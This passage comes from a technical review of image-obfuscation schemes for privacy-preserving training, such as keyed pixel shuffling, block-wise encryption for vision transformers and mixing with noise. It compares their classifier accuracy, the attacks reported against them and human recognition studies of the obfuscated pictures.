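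The other attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a picture was in the training set. Chen and colleagues measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training picture higher than one from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.70 with plain training, 0.66 with noise and 0.60 with CSVAR. Li and colleagues show curves close to those expected from guessing for VisualMixer on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

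CSVAR probably lowers the AUC because the network trains on a different version of each picture in every epoch and so is less able to memorise any of them. Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping training pictures, works in a similar way and hides nothing from the server. Stopping the training earlier may work even better. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary test, the attack did little better than guessing on a moderately trained network and reached an AUC of 0.70 only on a heavily overfitted one. They do not compare CSVAR with a network trained on plain pictures and stopped at that earlier point, so the fall from 0.70 to 0.60 does not show that an owner needs shuffling to prevent this attack.

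## Classifier accuracy when pixels are shuffled with a secret key

A keyed shuffle, which rearranges every window in the same way, need not reduce accuracy if the network's first layer has the right shape.

### Why a network can absorb the key

The first layer of a network calculates weighted sums of pixel values. Let $x$ be the list of values in a block and $w$ the list of weights, so that the sum is $w \cdot x$. The key corresponds to a permutation matrix $P$, a grid of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and column, which turns $x$ into the shuffled list $Px$. The transposed matrix $P^\top$ reverses the shuffle, and

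$$w \cdot (Px) = (P^\top w) \cdot x.$$

If $v$ is the best list of weights for plain pictures, the network can therefore get the same sums from shuffled pictures with the weights $Pv$.

In the grid at the start, the top-left window holds 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the key changes the order to 30, 10, 40, 20. The weights −1, 1, −1, 1 measure how much brighter the right column is than the left. They give 20 for the plain window but −40 for the shuffled one. If the key reorders the weights too, they become −1, −1, 1, 1, and the sum is −30 − 10 + 40 + 20 = 20 again. The reordered weights work for every window because the key shuffles every window the same way.

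Many schemes also invert some intensities, replacing a value $p$ with $255 - p$. A layer can absorb this by changing the sign of the weight and adjusting its bias, a constant that it adds to each sum:

$$-v(255 - p) + 255v = vp.$$

Suppose the key also inverts the second value of the shuffled window, so that 10 becomes 245. The weight for that position changes from −1 to 1 and the bias falls by 255, which gives −30 + 245 + 40 + 20 − 255 = 20.

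A network that starts from random weights should learn shuffled pictures as easily as plain ones if each filter covers exactly one block, because a reordered set of independent random weights is as likely as the original. In an ordinary convolutional network, the filters overlap and straddle the borders between blocks. When Ranke and colleagues trained a ResNet with no special first layer, a keyed shuffle lowered accuracy more as the blocks grew.

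### Tanaka's learnable image encryption

Tanaka's term "learnable image encryption" means changing a picture so that people can't recognise it but a network can still train on it. The 2018 scheme splits each pixel value into two half-values, its upper and lower four bits. For example, 200 is 12 × 16 + 8, so it becomes 12 and 8. Reversing a half-value means subtracting it from 15, so 12 becomes 3. The program shuffles the 96 half-values in every 4 by 4 pixel block in the same way, then joins them in pairs to make an ordinary colour picture again.

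The network's first layer has filters of 4 by 4 pixels and a stride of 4, so the filters move one whole block at a time. After a few more layers, the network enlarges the result to the original resolution and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

This layer can compensate exactly for a shuffle of whole pixel values, but not fully for a shuffle of half-values, because each new pixel may combine halves from two different places and a single weight multiplies both. On average, half of the original upper halves, which carry most of the brightness, become lower halves and count one-sixteenth as much. Later layers have to recover them unless the server splits the pixels into halves again before training.

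The difference in accuracy was small. On CIFAR-10, Tanaka reports 88.4% accuracy with plain pictures, 87.2% with a simple keyed shuffle and 86.3% with the full scheme. A conventional scrambling method based on a chaotic map reached 46.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the simple shuffle scored 60.2% and plain pictures 59.1%, so a difference of one point may be chance. The full scheme's advantage over the simple shuffle is that its output looked random, whereas the simple shuffle left the outline of the object visible.

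### Inverting pixels in place

The owner has less to upload if the server does the data augmentation, making shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. But shifting an encrypted picture by one pixel moves its block borders, so Tanaka's filters cover parts of several blocks. Sirichotedumrong, Maekawa and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks with Pixel-Based Image Encryption Considering Data Augmentation*, found that Tanaka's scheme reached 85.84% on CIFAR-10 when the owner augmented the pictures before encrypting them, but only 56.41% when the server augmented them after encryption.

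The scheme by Sirichotedumrong and colleagues leaves every pixel in place. It inverts each red, green and blue value with a probability of one half and can also change the order of the three colours, which gives 48 possible variants of a pixel. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so it can't flip their sign only where a value was inverted. But it can measure how far a value is from mid-grey, which is the same for a value and its inverse, such as 10 and 245. The adaptation layers they put in front of the classifier look at one pixel at a time and could learn features like this distance.

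With inversion alone, when the owner augmented the pictures, an 18-layer ResNet without adaptation layers scored 92.94%, almost the same as the 92.98% for plain pictures. When the server augmented them instead, accuracy fell to 85.15% without adaptation layers and 86.99% with them. The drop suggests the network had partly learned which positions the key inverted, since shifting and mirroring move that pattern.

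### A different key for each block

MaungMaung and Kiya (2023) point out in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* that both schemes later proved vulnerable to attackers who had only the encrypted pictures. In *Block-wise Scrambled Image Recognition Using Adaptation Network*, Madono, Tanaka and colleagues (2020) had already tried to strengthen Tanaka's scheme by giving each block its own key and shuffling the blocks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so it needs 64 keys for the pixels and one for the order of the blocks.

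All pictures still share this set of keys, so a network can learn them in principle. But it needs separate weights for each block position, because one filter can't account for 64 permutations. The adaptation network therefore has a small sub-network for each block, followed by a trainable matrix that can put the blocks back in order. During training, one penalty pushes most entries of this matrix towards zero, as in a permutation matrix. Another encourages smooth results, since neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be similar.

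On CIFAR-10, the adaptation network raised accuracy from 67.10% to 83.06%. Without the network, the classifier reached 96.70% on plain pictures. Adding it lowered that figure to 85.32%, so most of the remaining loss may come from the network itself. On CIFAR-100, the full scheme reached 62.97%, compared with 83.59% for plain pictures. Madono and colleagues acknowledge that the server could study the trained network to learn how the scrambling works.

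In the same experiments, accuracy under Tanaka's original scheme was 94.94% with no adaptation layers and 94.49% with Tanaka's adaptation layers. A deep network can evidently learn a single key for blocks this small without a special first layer.

### Schemes that work with JPEG

Shuffling pixels makes JPEG files larger, because JPEG saves space by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels. "Encryption-then-compression" schemes avoid this by keeping neighbouring pixels together within each block. In the procedure MaungMaung and Kiya describe, the program divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 pixels and shuffles the blocks. It then rotates or mirrors each block, inverts the colours of about half of them, and reorders the colour channels in each.

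A block can have any of eight orientations and six colour channel orders, and its values can be inverted or not, which gives 96 variants. A first layer could compensate for any one variant, since each is a permutation with or without an inversion, but the variant differs between blocks. With 4 by 4 blocks, Madono and colleagues' classifier reached 85.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an adaptation network and 89.09% with theirs. Ranke and colleagues found that larger blocks helped their ResNet on such images, because moving a few large pieces preserves more of the layout.

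Chuman and Kiya (2022), in *Security Evaluation of Compressible Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification*, examined an extended version that divides each block into smaller ones and shuffles those too. It can use separate keys for the three colour channels, which made the images harder to reassemble. They did not measure how this affects classification.

### Networks that already work in patches

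The first layer of a vision transformer already has the right shape. Its patches are often 16 by 16 pixels, and it multiplies the 768 colour values of each patch by the same matrix $E$, called the patch embedding. It then adds a position embedding, a learned list of numbers for each place in the picture. The later layers have no other information about the order of the patches.

*Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer* (2022) pointed out that these two embeddings reduce the effect of block-wise encryption. If the blocks and patches are the same size, the patch embedding can compensate for a keyed shuffle and inversion inside the blocks. The position embeddings can compensate for a fixed rearrangement of the blocks, because each list of numbers can move with its block.

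ConvMixer, a smaller network, also starts with a patch embedding but then applies convolutions to neighbouring patches. It has no position embeddings, so it cannot easily adjust to a change in block order. Qi, MaungMaung and Kiya (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using ConvMixer with Adaptive Permutation Matrix*, used one key to move the blocks, another to shuffle the pixels in every block and a third to invert some of the pixels. They added a trainable 196 by 196 matrix to restore the blocks to their original order, which raised accuracy from 89.14% to 92.65%. The whole network has 5.35 million parameters, compared with 29.31 million for Madono and colleagues' classifier and adaptation network.

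*Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation* (Lin, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2025) shows that training the patch embedding helps a transformer adapt to the key. The researchers took a transformer trained on plain photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images shuffled with a key. Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a few added weights, reached 90.05% accuracy with the patch embedding fixed and 96.35% when the patch embedding was trained too. The second result was slightly better than the 96.16% from retraining the whole network, with less than 1% as many trainable parameters.

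The owner can also apply the key to the patch embedding directly instead of leaving the network to learn it. In the method of *Efficient Fine-Tuning with Domain Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer* (2024), the owner does this to a pretrained model before further training on encrypted pictures. Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, do it to a finished detector. They write each patch as a row $x$, so the two changes cancel:

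$$(xP^\top)(PE) = xE.$$

Their largest detector had an average precision of 56.6 out of 100 on plain pictures and 55.8 on encrypted ones. When they encrypted the pictures but left the model unchanged, it scored 0.4. They attribute the 0.8-point loss to JPEG compression, which would make sense if they saved the shuffled pictures as JPEG files and so compressed them a second time. VisualMixer's fresh shuffle caused a far larger loss in object detection.

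Sueyoshi and colleagues used a published detector already trained on plain pictures, so the method protects only the pictures that users submit later. Since the detector's weights are public, a server can download them, match the rows of the original patch embedding with those of the reordered one, and recover the key. To prevent this, a real service would have to keep the plain version of its model secret.

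### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

In every row of the table, the training and test pictures share one set of keys. The owner augments the pictures before encrypting them unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Study | Scheme | Network | Plain | Encrypted | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | Keyed shuffle only | Residual network with block layer | 88.4% | 87.2% | 1.2 |
| Tanaka | Full scheme | Residual network with block layer | 88.4% | 86.3% | 2.1 |
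| Madono and colleagues | Tanaka's scheme | ShakeDrop | 96.70% | 94.94% | 1.76 |
| Sirichotedumrong and colleagues | Tanaka's scheme | ResNet-18 | 92.98% | 85.84% | 7.14 |
| Sirichotedumrong and colleagues | Pixel inversion | ResNet-18 | 92.98% | 92.94% | 0.04 |
| Sirichotedumrong and colleagues | Pixel inversion and colour shuffling, augmentation by server | ResNet-18 with adaptation | 92.98% | 86.16% | 6.82 |
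| Madono and colleagues | JPEG-compatible | ShakeDrop with adaptation | 96.70% | 89.09% | 7.61 |
| Madono and colleagues | Separate key for each block | ShakeDrop with adaptation | 96.70% | 83.06% | 13.64 |
| Qi and colleagues | One key for all blocks, blocks moved | ConvMixer with matrix | 96.80% | 92.65% | 4.15 |
| Lin and colleagues | One key for all blocks | Vision transformer | 97.98% | 96.35% | 1.63 |

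The loss depends on the network as well as the scheme, since Tanaka's scheme lowered accuracy by 1.76 points in one study and 7.14 in another. Block sizes are also hard to compare, because Qi's and Lin's teams both enlarged the 32-pixel pictures to 224 pixels before dividing them into 16 by 16 blocks, so each block covers only about 2.3 by 2.3 original pixels. Averaging each block in the Lin team's pictures gives a 14 by 14 greyscale thumbnail, which keeps much of the shape in a picture that was only 32 pixels wide. Tanaka's 4 by 4 blocks are coarser, dividing each picture into a grid of only 8 by 8.

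### A different key for each image

A network can still learn a key that changes from block to block but stays the same for every picture, though it needs more weights to do so. If the key changes from picture to picture, there is no fixed permutation to learn, and the network has to rely on features that don't depend on pixel order. Greater secrecy then starts to reduce accuracy even for a network with a suitable first layer.

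Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2025), in *Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer*, tested a scheme that first moves the 16 by 16 blocks of a picture, then shuffles the pixels inside each block or inside smaller sub-blocks. The key for the pixels is new for every picture and can also differ between blocks. Nobody has to keep this key, so the pixel step amounts to a fresh shuffle each time. Despite the title, the key for moving the blocks is the same for everyone.

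A transformer trained on pictures shuffled with a single key failed on test pictures shuffled with other keys. Training with many different keys improved accuracy on those test pictures by 82% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on 30 classes from Tiny ImageNet. If these are percentage points, the single-key model can't have scored above 18% and 17%, respectively. The model trained on many keys exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was clearly lower than on plain pictures. Smaller sub-blocks gave better results on both datasets.

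The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of how accurate classifiers would be on larger photographs. Hirose and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 pixels on each side, so a sub-block of 8 by 8 pixels is hardly bigger than one original pixel, and shuffling it removes almost no detail.

In a harder test, Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management*, trained a transformer to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used 768 by 768 pixel pictures, with new keys for each one, and left the blocks in place. The table gives the share of pixels labelled correctly and the mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

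| Pictures | Correct pixels | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.90% | 61.63 |
| Shuffled, 4 by 4 sub-blocks | 91.65% | 56.13 |
| Shuffled, 8 by 8 sub-blocks | 90.26% | 50.00 |
| Shuffled, 16 by 16 blocks | 88.44% | 44.51 |

With the largest blocks, the share of correct pixels fell by less than 5 points, but the score that gives each class equal weight lost more than a quarter of its value. Roads and buildings cover most of a street scene and are easy to label even without fine detail. Thin or distant objects cover few pixels, so mislabeling them barely changes the share of correct pixels but can greatly lower the other score.

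### Who needs the key

A classifier trained with one key works only on pictures encrypted with that key, so everyone who submits pictures needs a copy. If one user leaks it, everyone else's pictures are at risk. Hirose and colleagues add that replacing the key normally means retraining the model. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training took about two and a half hours (30 epochs at 293 seconds each), and re-encrypting the 50,000 training pictures would take another half hour.

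The key is easier to replace when the owner applies it to a model that is already trained. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues report in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* that accuracy is the same as with plain pictures when the model and test pictures are transformed with the same key. Since their method needs no special training data, the owner can switch to a new key without retraining. But the owner must already have a model trained on plain pictures, and a hospital that cannot train its own model does not have one.

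Joint training is harder still. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) notes that designers of earlier schemes had not considered several clients training one model together. A single hospital can keep its key on one machine, but hospitals that share a classifier must either trust one another with a common key or use separate keys and accept lower accuracy.

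## Recognition tests with people and the privacy scores built on them

Classifier accuracy does not measure whether people can still recognise the pictures. Raynal and colleagues tested both recognition and accuracy. They showed obfuscated pictures to people, looked for a score that predicts when people fail to recognise them, and then trained classifiers on pictures with high scores.

### The survey

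Each of 24 participants, mostly students aged 23 to 34, looked at 49 obfuscated pictures. Twelve saw dogs of ten well-known breeds, at 256 by 256 pixels. The other twelve saw pictures from STL-10, which contains 96-pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. Every picture was a blend of two or three originals from different classes. Most also had noise, shuffling, pixelization, blurring or randomly swapped pixels. Raynal and colleagues chose strengths that made the task neither too easy nor too hard, with σ between 10 and 40 and shuffling windows between 4 and 16.

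The survey listed all ten classes under each picture, along with the option "I cannot tell". Participants could tick several classes if they saw several objects, but were supposed to choose "I cannot tell" when in doubt. They could zoom in and out and take their time, but they could not edit the picture. A real observer can also edit the picture, for example by blurring a pixelized one, which Croft and colleagues note can help people recognise it.

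### Scores that predict recognition

Raynal and colleagues compared the answers with five scores that measure how much a picture differs from its original. The best known is SSIM. For a small patch $x$ of the original and the same patch $y$ of the obfuscated picture, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2c_{xy} + C_2}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + C_2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness of a patch, $s^2$ its variance and $c_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. A program averages the result over the whole picture. Identical pictures score 1, so dSSIM, which is one minus SSIM, is 0 for an unchanged picture and rises as the resemblance fades.

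HaarPSI compares the wavelet coefficients of two pictures, which measure how much brighter one part of a small area is than the part next to it, and gives some areas more weight than others. dHaar is one minus HaarPSI. The other three scores were the mean squared error (MSE) between pixels, pHash, which compares short fingerprints of the pictures, and FID, which compares the features a trained network extracts from them.

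Suppose an owner treats a picture as hidden when its score exceeds some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of unrecognised originals that the owner correctly treats as hidden, and the false-positive rate is the share of recognised originals that the owner wrongly treats as hidden. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random unrecognised original has a higher score than a random recognised one.

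| Score | AUC, dog breeds | AUC, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| dHaar | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| dSSIM | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| pHash | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| MSE | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| FID | 0.59 | 0.65 |

These AUCs may overstate how well the scores predict recognition, because Raynal and colleagues compared each blend with all of its originals, including the faint ones. A faint original usually differs a lot from the blend and is hard to recognise, so almost any score rates it correctly. An owner mainly needs to know whether people can recognise the strongest original.

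### What the threshold means for one picture

Two common rules for choosing a threshold gave dSSIM values of 0.63 and 0.65 for the dog images, with false-positive rates of 27% and 25%. For STL-10, the same rules gave 0.66 and 0.61, with false-positive rates of 14% and 22%.

The share of pictures above the threshold that people can recognise depends not only on the false-positive rate of 25% but also on how many pictures people recognise overall, which Raynal and colleagues do not report. At a threshold of 0.65 on the dogs, the true-positive rate was 74%. With these rates, participants would have recognised about 10% of the pictures above the threshold if they recognised a quarter of all the pictures, about 25% if they recognised half, and about 50% if they recognised three quarters. These figures are for a single viewer, whereas a curious server operator can show a picture to many people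 and needs only one to recognise it.

Both rules treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. As Raynal and colleagues point out, an owner who cares more about secrecy can choose a higher threshold. But reaching it takes stronger obfuscation, which may lower accuracy.

They consider their thresholds cautious because the pictures were easy and the survey listed the possible answers. They expect medical images to need much less obfuscation but did not test this, and a radiologist may recognise things that a student would miss. Viewers also had to name only the class, which the server already has, so the survey did not test whether they could learn anything the owner wants to hide.

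### Accuracy with mixing

Mixing began as a way to improve classifiers, in a technique called mixup that blends two training pictures and their labels with a random weight. Random weights are often close to 0 or 1, which would leave one picture almost intact, so Raynal and colleagues fixed the weight. They also use only the label of the picture with the larger weight, because a blended label would reveal the weights to the server. If the weights are equal, the program picks one of the two labels at random.

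They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 22,800 pictures of cats and dogs and tested it on 2,000 clean ones. "Same class" in the table means the program blended cats only with cats and dogs only with dogs. The dSSIM scores for same-class blending were within 0.04 of those shown.

| Obfuscation | Weight of main picture | dSSIM | Accuracy | Accuracy, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 93.35% | 93.35% |
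| Mixing only | 0.75 | 0.14 | 92.75% | 92.45% |
| Mixing only | 0.5 | 0.32 | 79.45% | 79.20% |
| Noise, σ = 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 91.30% | 88.94% |
| Noise, σ = 20 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 69.00% | 81.85% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 85.55% | 86.60% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 71.20% | 79.20% |
| Shuffling, window size 4 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 88.35% | 84.85% |
| Shuffling, window size 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 68.40% | 85.30% |
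| Shuffling, window size 8 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 80.45% | 84.95% |
| Shuffling, window size 8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 69.20% | 83.90% |
| Pixelization, s = 32 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 80.10% | 79.90% |
| Pixelization, s = 16 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 67.70% | 67.40% |

Noise with mixing gave the best result, lowering accuracy by about 2 points at a dSSIM of 0.65, compared with 8 to 13 points at 0.63 for shuffling with mixing. Raynal and colleagues conclude that an owner can get adequate privacy while losing a few points of accuracy.

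Blending within a class helped most when the two pictures had equal weight. A network learns very little from a half-cat, half-dog picture with a randomly chosen label, whereas a blend of two dogs always has the right label.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. With equal weights and no class restriction, accuracy rose by 2.2 points when the noise increased from 20 to 30. With same-class blends of equal weight, accuracy rose from 79.20% to 85.30% when 4 by 4 shuffling was added. Shuffling may make it harder for the network to memorise its training pictures, but random variation between training runs is at least as likely to explain the gain. The 2-point loss from noise is 41 more mistakes in 2,000 pictures, so it could easily be larger or smaller in another run.

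The task is also easy, because many small differences between cats and dogs remain after a light blend. Since the test pictures were clean, the results do not show how well the model would classify obfuscated ones.

### Why noise scores so well

The pictures behind the 91.30% result were probably easier to recognise than their dSSIM of 0.65 suggests. When the survey blended two pictures, the stronger one had a weight of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. In the classifier experiment it had 0.75, so it was clearer than in any two-picture blend the participants saw. Mixing also weakens the noise. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, noise of σ = 20 on both pictures falls to

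$$20\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 15.8.$$

Mixing alone gave a dSSIM of 0.14, so most of the 0.65 came from this fairly light noise. SSIM is very sensitive to noise on flat surfaces, where the original image has little variance. For noise of this strength, the formula gives a dSSIM of about 0.70 in a patch of wall whose pixels have a standard deviation of 5, but only 0.12 in a patch of fur with a standard deviation of 30. A photograph with a plain background can therefore have a high dSSIM while the animal in front of it stays clear.

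MSE leads to a very different conclusion. If the pixels of unrelated photographs have a standard deviation of 60, the blend differs from its main picture by an MSE of about 700, well below the same survey's MSE thresholds of 2,178 to 2,965. MSE agreed with the participants less well than dSSIM did, but the two measures conflict so much here that the actual cat and dog images should be shown to people, which Raynal and colleagues did not do.

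They say that their thresholds do not depend on the type of obfuscation, but they give no separate results for each type. Each group of twelve participants saw only 84 noisy blends in total, so separate results would have been rough. The 0.65 is an average for the dataset, so if individual scores are spread evenly around it, half the pictures fall below it.

For shuffling, an observer can lower the score by averaging every window, which turns the shuffled blend into a pixelized one. The paper describes s as the side length of the pixelization squares, but its results make sense only if s is the number of squares along each side of the picture, since s = 16 hid more than s = 32. On that reading, s = 32 means squares of 8 by 8 pixels in a 256-pixel picture, and averaging the windows of size 8 would reduce the dSSIM from 0.63 to 0.52, well below the threshold. The accuracies are also nearly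 the same, 80.45% and 80.10%, as expected if the network learned mainly from the window averages.

### The attacks in the study

Raynal and colleagues also tried an attack from *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), which argues that making a picture unrecognisable to people may no longer be enough for privacy. The attacker trains a network on labelled obfuscated pictures and uses it to classify others. On STL-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, the network correctly classified 73% of clean pictures and 67% of pixelized ones, but only 23% with pixelization and mixing, 21% with noise and mixing, and 19% with shuffling and mixing.

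These low rates cannot be compared with the 91.30% for cats and dogs, because Raynal and colleagues ran the attack on ten classes but measured accuracy on two. They also set the obfuscation strengths for the attack slightly above the STL-10 threshold and did not list them. If a network learns so little from obfuscated STL-10 pictures, the owner's classifier might also do badly on that dataset, even on clean test pictures, but nobody measured this. Like the survey, the attack tests only whether the label can be identified.

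Raynal and colleagues' denoising test was weak. They applied a standard denoiser from OpenCV, an image-processing library, to 1,000 noisy blends, and dSSIM fell by only 0.0001. This suggests that the denoiser barely changed the pictures, perhaps because its usual settings suit much fainter noise. They did not train a denoiser on their own noise, although doing so had greatly improved face recognition in experiments by Parnami's team.

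Blurring combined with mixing failed when a Wiener filter reduced its average dSSIM by 43%, to 0.41. Raynal and colleagues suggest the score fell because blurring pictures before mixing them gives the same result as blurring the blend, so one operation can undo the blur for the whole blend. However, the SciPy function they cite removes noise, not blur, so it is unclear why the score fell so far. They also dropped the method that swaps pixels between pictures, because an attacker might separate the two sets of pixels and fill in the gaps.

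The most serious untested attack would use the 20 fresh versions of each picture that the server receives. The server could look for blends with a shared original by comparing each blend from one epoch with each blend from the next. This takes $N^2$ comparisons for $N$ pictures, or about 520 million for this dataset, far fewer than the order of $N!$ that Raynal and colleagues argue would be needed. At a weight of 0.75 and σ = 20, two blends with the same main picture would have a correlation of about 0.8, while unrelated photographs usually have a much lower one. Averaging the 20 matched versions would leave the main picture, a faint average of all the others, and an error of about 5 grey levels. Attackers later matched blends in a similar way to break InstaHide, another mixing scheme.

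### Mixing with differential privacy

Mixing pictures and adding noise can also provide a formal privacy guarantee. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing differentially private datasets using random mixing*, average $l$ randomly chosen pictures and add noise to the result. Each original contributes only $1/l$ of the average, so a larger $l$ needs less noise for the same ε. But averaging also removes detail, so some intermediate $l$ gives the best accuracy. Neighbouring datasets differ in one picture, and the guarantee covers everything released, so it also holds against the server, unlike the guarantee of DP-SGD.

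In *DP-CDA*, Saha, Tonoy and Imtiaz (2024) tested a variant that averages only pictures of the same class. They clip each picture to a maximum length $c$, so replacing one of the $l$ pictures in an average changes it by at most $2c/l$. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures, averaged over ten runs.

| Pictures averaged | MNIST, no noise | MNIST, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 |
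|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.85% | 10.81% | 72.10% | 10.01% |
| 2 | 97.46% | 70.76% | 68.16% | 19.22% |
| 4 | 94.62% | 78.07% | 62.41% | 23.13% |
| 8 | 90.45% | 76.73% | 55.17% | 18.28% |
| 32 | 82.37% | 67.38% | 37.58% | 20.26% |
| 512 | 76.03% | 15.75% | 25.74% | 10.61% |

Without mixing, the necessary noise lowered the network's accuracy to chance. Averaging four pictures worked best on both datasets, but accuracy still fell by 21 points on MNIST and 49 on CIFAR-10. Even with these losses, the privacy guarantee of ε = 10 is fairly weak.

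Saha and colleagues also ran Lee and colleagues' method, which reached 80.0% on MNIST at ε = 20 and 78.2% at ε = 10, but only 24.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 20. They report that their own method usually did better, but most of the figures they give for it in this comparison equal the average of its ten runs plus one standard deviation. At ε = 20, its plain averages were 78.1% on MNIST and 23.2% on CIFAR-10, both slightly below the results for Lee and colleagues' method.

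Raynal and colleagues say that Lee and colleagues' method lowers accuracy by about 20 points at best, compared with 2 for theirs. The 20-point figure is for easy pictures such as MNIST digits, and the two methods do not offer the same protection. With the noise that gave 91.30% accuracy, replacing one cat picture with an unrelated one has a ρ of about 1.6 million in a single epoch, so the noise alone provides no useful privacy guarantee.

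Averaging pictures causes much of the loss in accuracy even without noise. In *SGD on Random Mixtures*, an earlier paper from the same group, Lee and colleagues blended pictures with random weights and their labels in the same way. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.4% with eight pictures per blend and 31.5% with 128, compared with about 70% for ordinary training. They describe blends of 128 pictures as almost indistinguishable to the human eye. They also tested photographs of skin lesions, but ordinary training did worse than guessing in one of the five settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about medical use.

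Li, Cao and Yao (2024), in *NeuroMixGDP*, attribute the accuracy loss to blends that can look like real pictures from a different class, which confuses the network. When a blend combines many classes, its label also approaches an even mixture of them all, and noise then hides what is left. At ε = 8, a small network trained on the blends of Lee and colleagues reached 32.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.22% on plain pictures. A 50-layer ResNet reached 15.52%, compared with 94.31%.

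Their solution is to blend features instead of pixels. The owner runs each picture through a network trained on other data, then mixes the outputs and adds noise. The classes are much further apart in these outputs than in the pixels. With a 152-layer ResNet, this gave 90.83% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 95.92% without privacy. The owner doesn't have to train the large network, but does have to run it on every picture before uploading.

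### Do similarity scores match what people see?

Researchers used SSIM as a privacy score before Raynal and colleagues tested it. *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) relied on earlier findings that SSIM agrees with people's judgments of image quality. But image quality doesn't measure privacy, because people can recognise the content of a low-quality picture, and a picture that looks clean may still hide the one detail that matters.

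Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, found much weaker agreement. Five people judged whether they could recognise pictures that attackers had reconstructed from the gradients of 14 classifiers per dataset. The judges picked a class from a list of 20 for common objects, and compared the reconstruction with the original for faces and dog breeds. Sun and colleagues then ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, once using the judges' answers and once using each score.

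They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For SSIM, τ was between 0.29 and 0.53 on the five datasets. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 65% of classifier pairs in the same order at a τ of 0.29 and about 76% at 0.53, compared with 50% for guessing.

This does not directly contradict the AUCs of 0.80 and 0.86. Sun and colleagues compared averages for whole classifiers, which may differ only slightly, while Raynal and colleagues compared individual pictures with very different amounts of obfuscation. SSIM may be good enough to separate light obfuscation from heavy, but not to choose between two methods of similar strength, which an owner often has to do.

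Sun and colleagues also trained a network on the judges' answers to produce a new score, SemSim. The network learns to place an original close to its recognisable reconstructions and far from the unrecognisable ones. On datasets left out of its training, SemSim's agreement with the judges (τ) ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. It was lowest for dog breeds, which the judges found hard to tell apart. An ordinary classifier with 82% accuracy on clean pictures did about as well (τ = 0.70) on the one dataset where they tried it, but a weaker classifier reached only 0.50. Nobody appears to have tested SemSim on noised or shuffled pictures.

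### Other experiments with people

Larger studies have tested pictures in which only a person or an object is obscured. In *Effectiveness and Users' Experience of Obfuscation as a Privacy-Enhancing Technology*, Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2017) asked 271 people to match a person in a group photo to one of several ID photos, which included people of similar appearance, or to none. Blurring and pixelization were ineffective at preventing identification. Replacing the person with a drawn figure, or removing them and filling in the background, worked well. These two methods discard the details of the person, so a classifier could not learn from those details either.

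The participants did not know the people in the photos. Friends or colleagues may do better. Raynal et al. cite an earlier experiment in which people still recognised famous faces in blurred and pixelized film clips. *Blur vs. Block*, an experiment with 53 participants, found that covering a person with a solid block hid their identity better than blurring, but viewers liked the block least.

Hasan, Hassan and colleagues (2018), in *Viewer Experience of Obscuring Scene Elements in Photos to Enhance Privacy*, tested more kinds of detail. They showed 570 people scenes with one of eleven filters and asked about 20 things, including the text on a monitor, a person's age and the type of food on a table. Different filters protected different details, so a picture that hides one may reveal another, which a single threshold from a test with dog breeds cannot measure.

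The strengths of the blurring, pixelization and edge filters came from a smaller study, in which each filter was weakened until people recognised the object. The strongest setting was the average level at which they recognised it, plus one standard deviation. If those levels follow a bell curve, people would still recognise the object in about one attempt in six at that setting.

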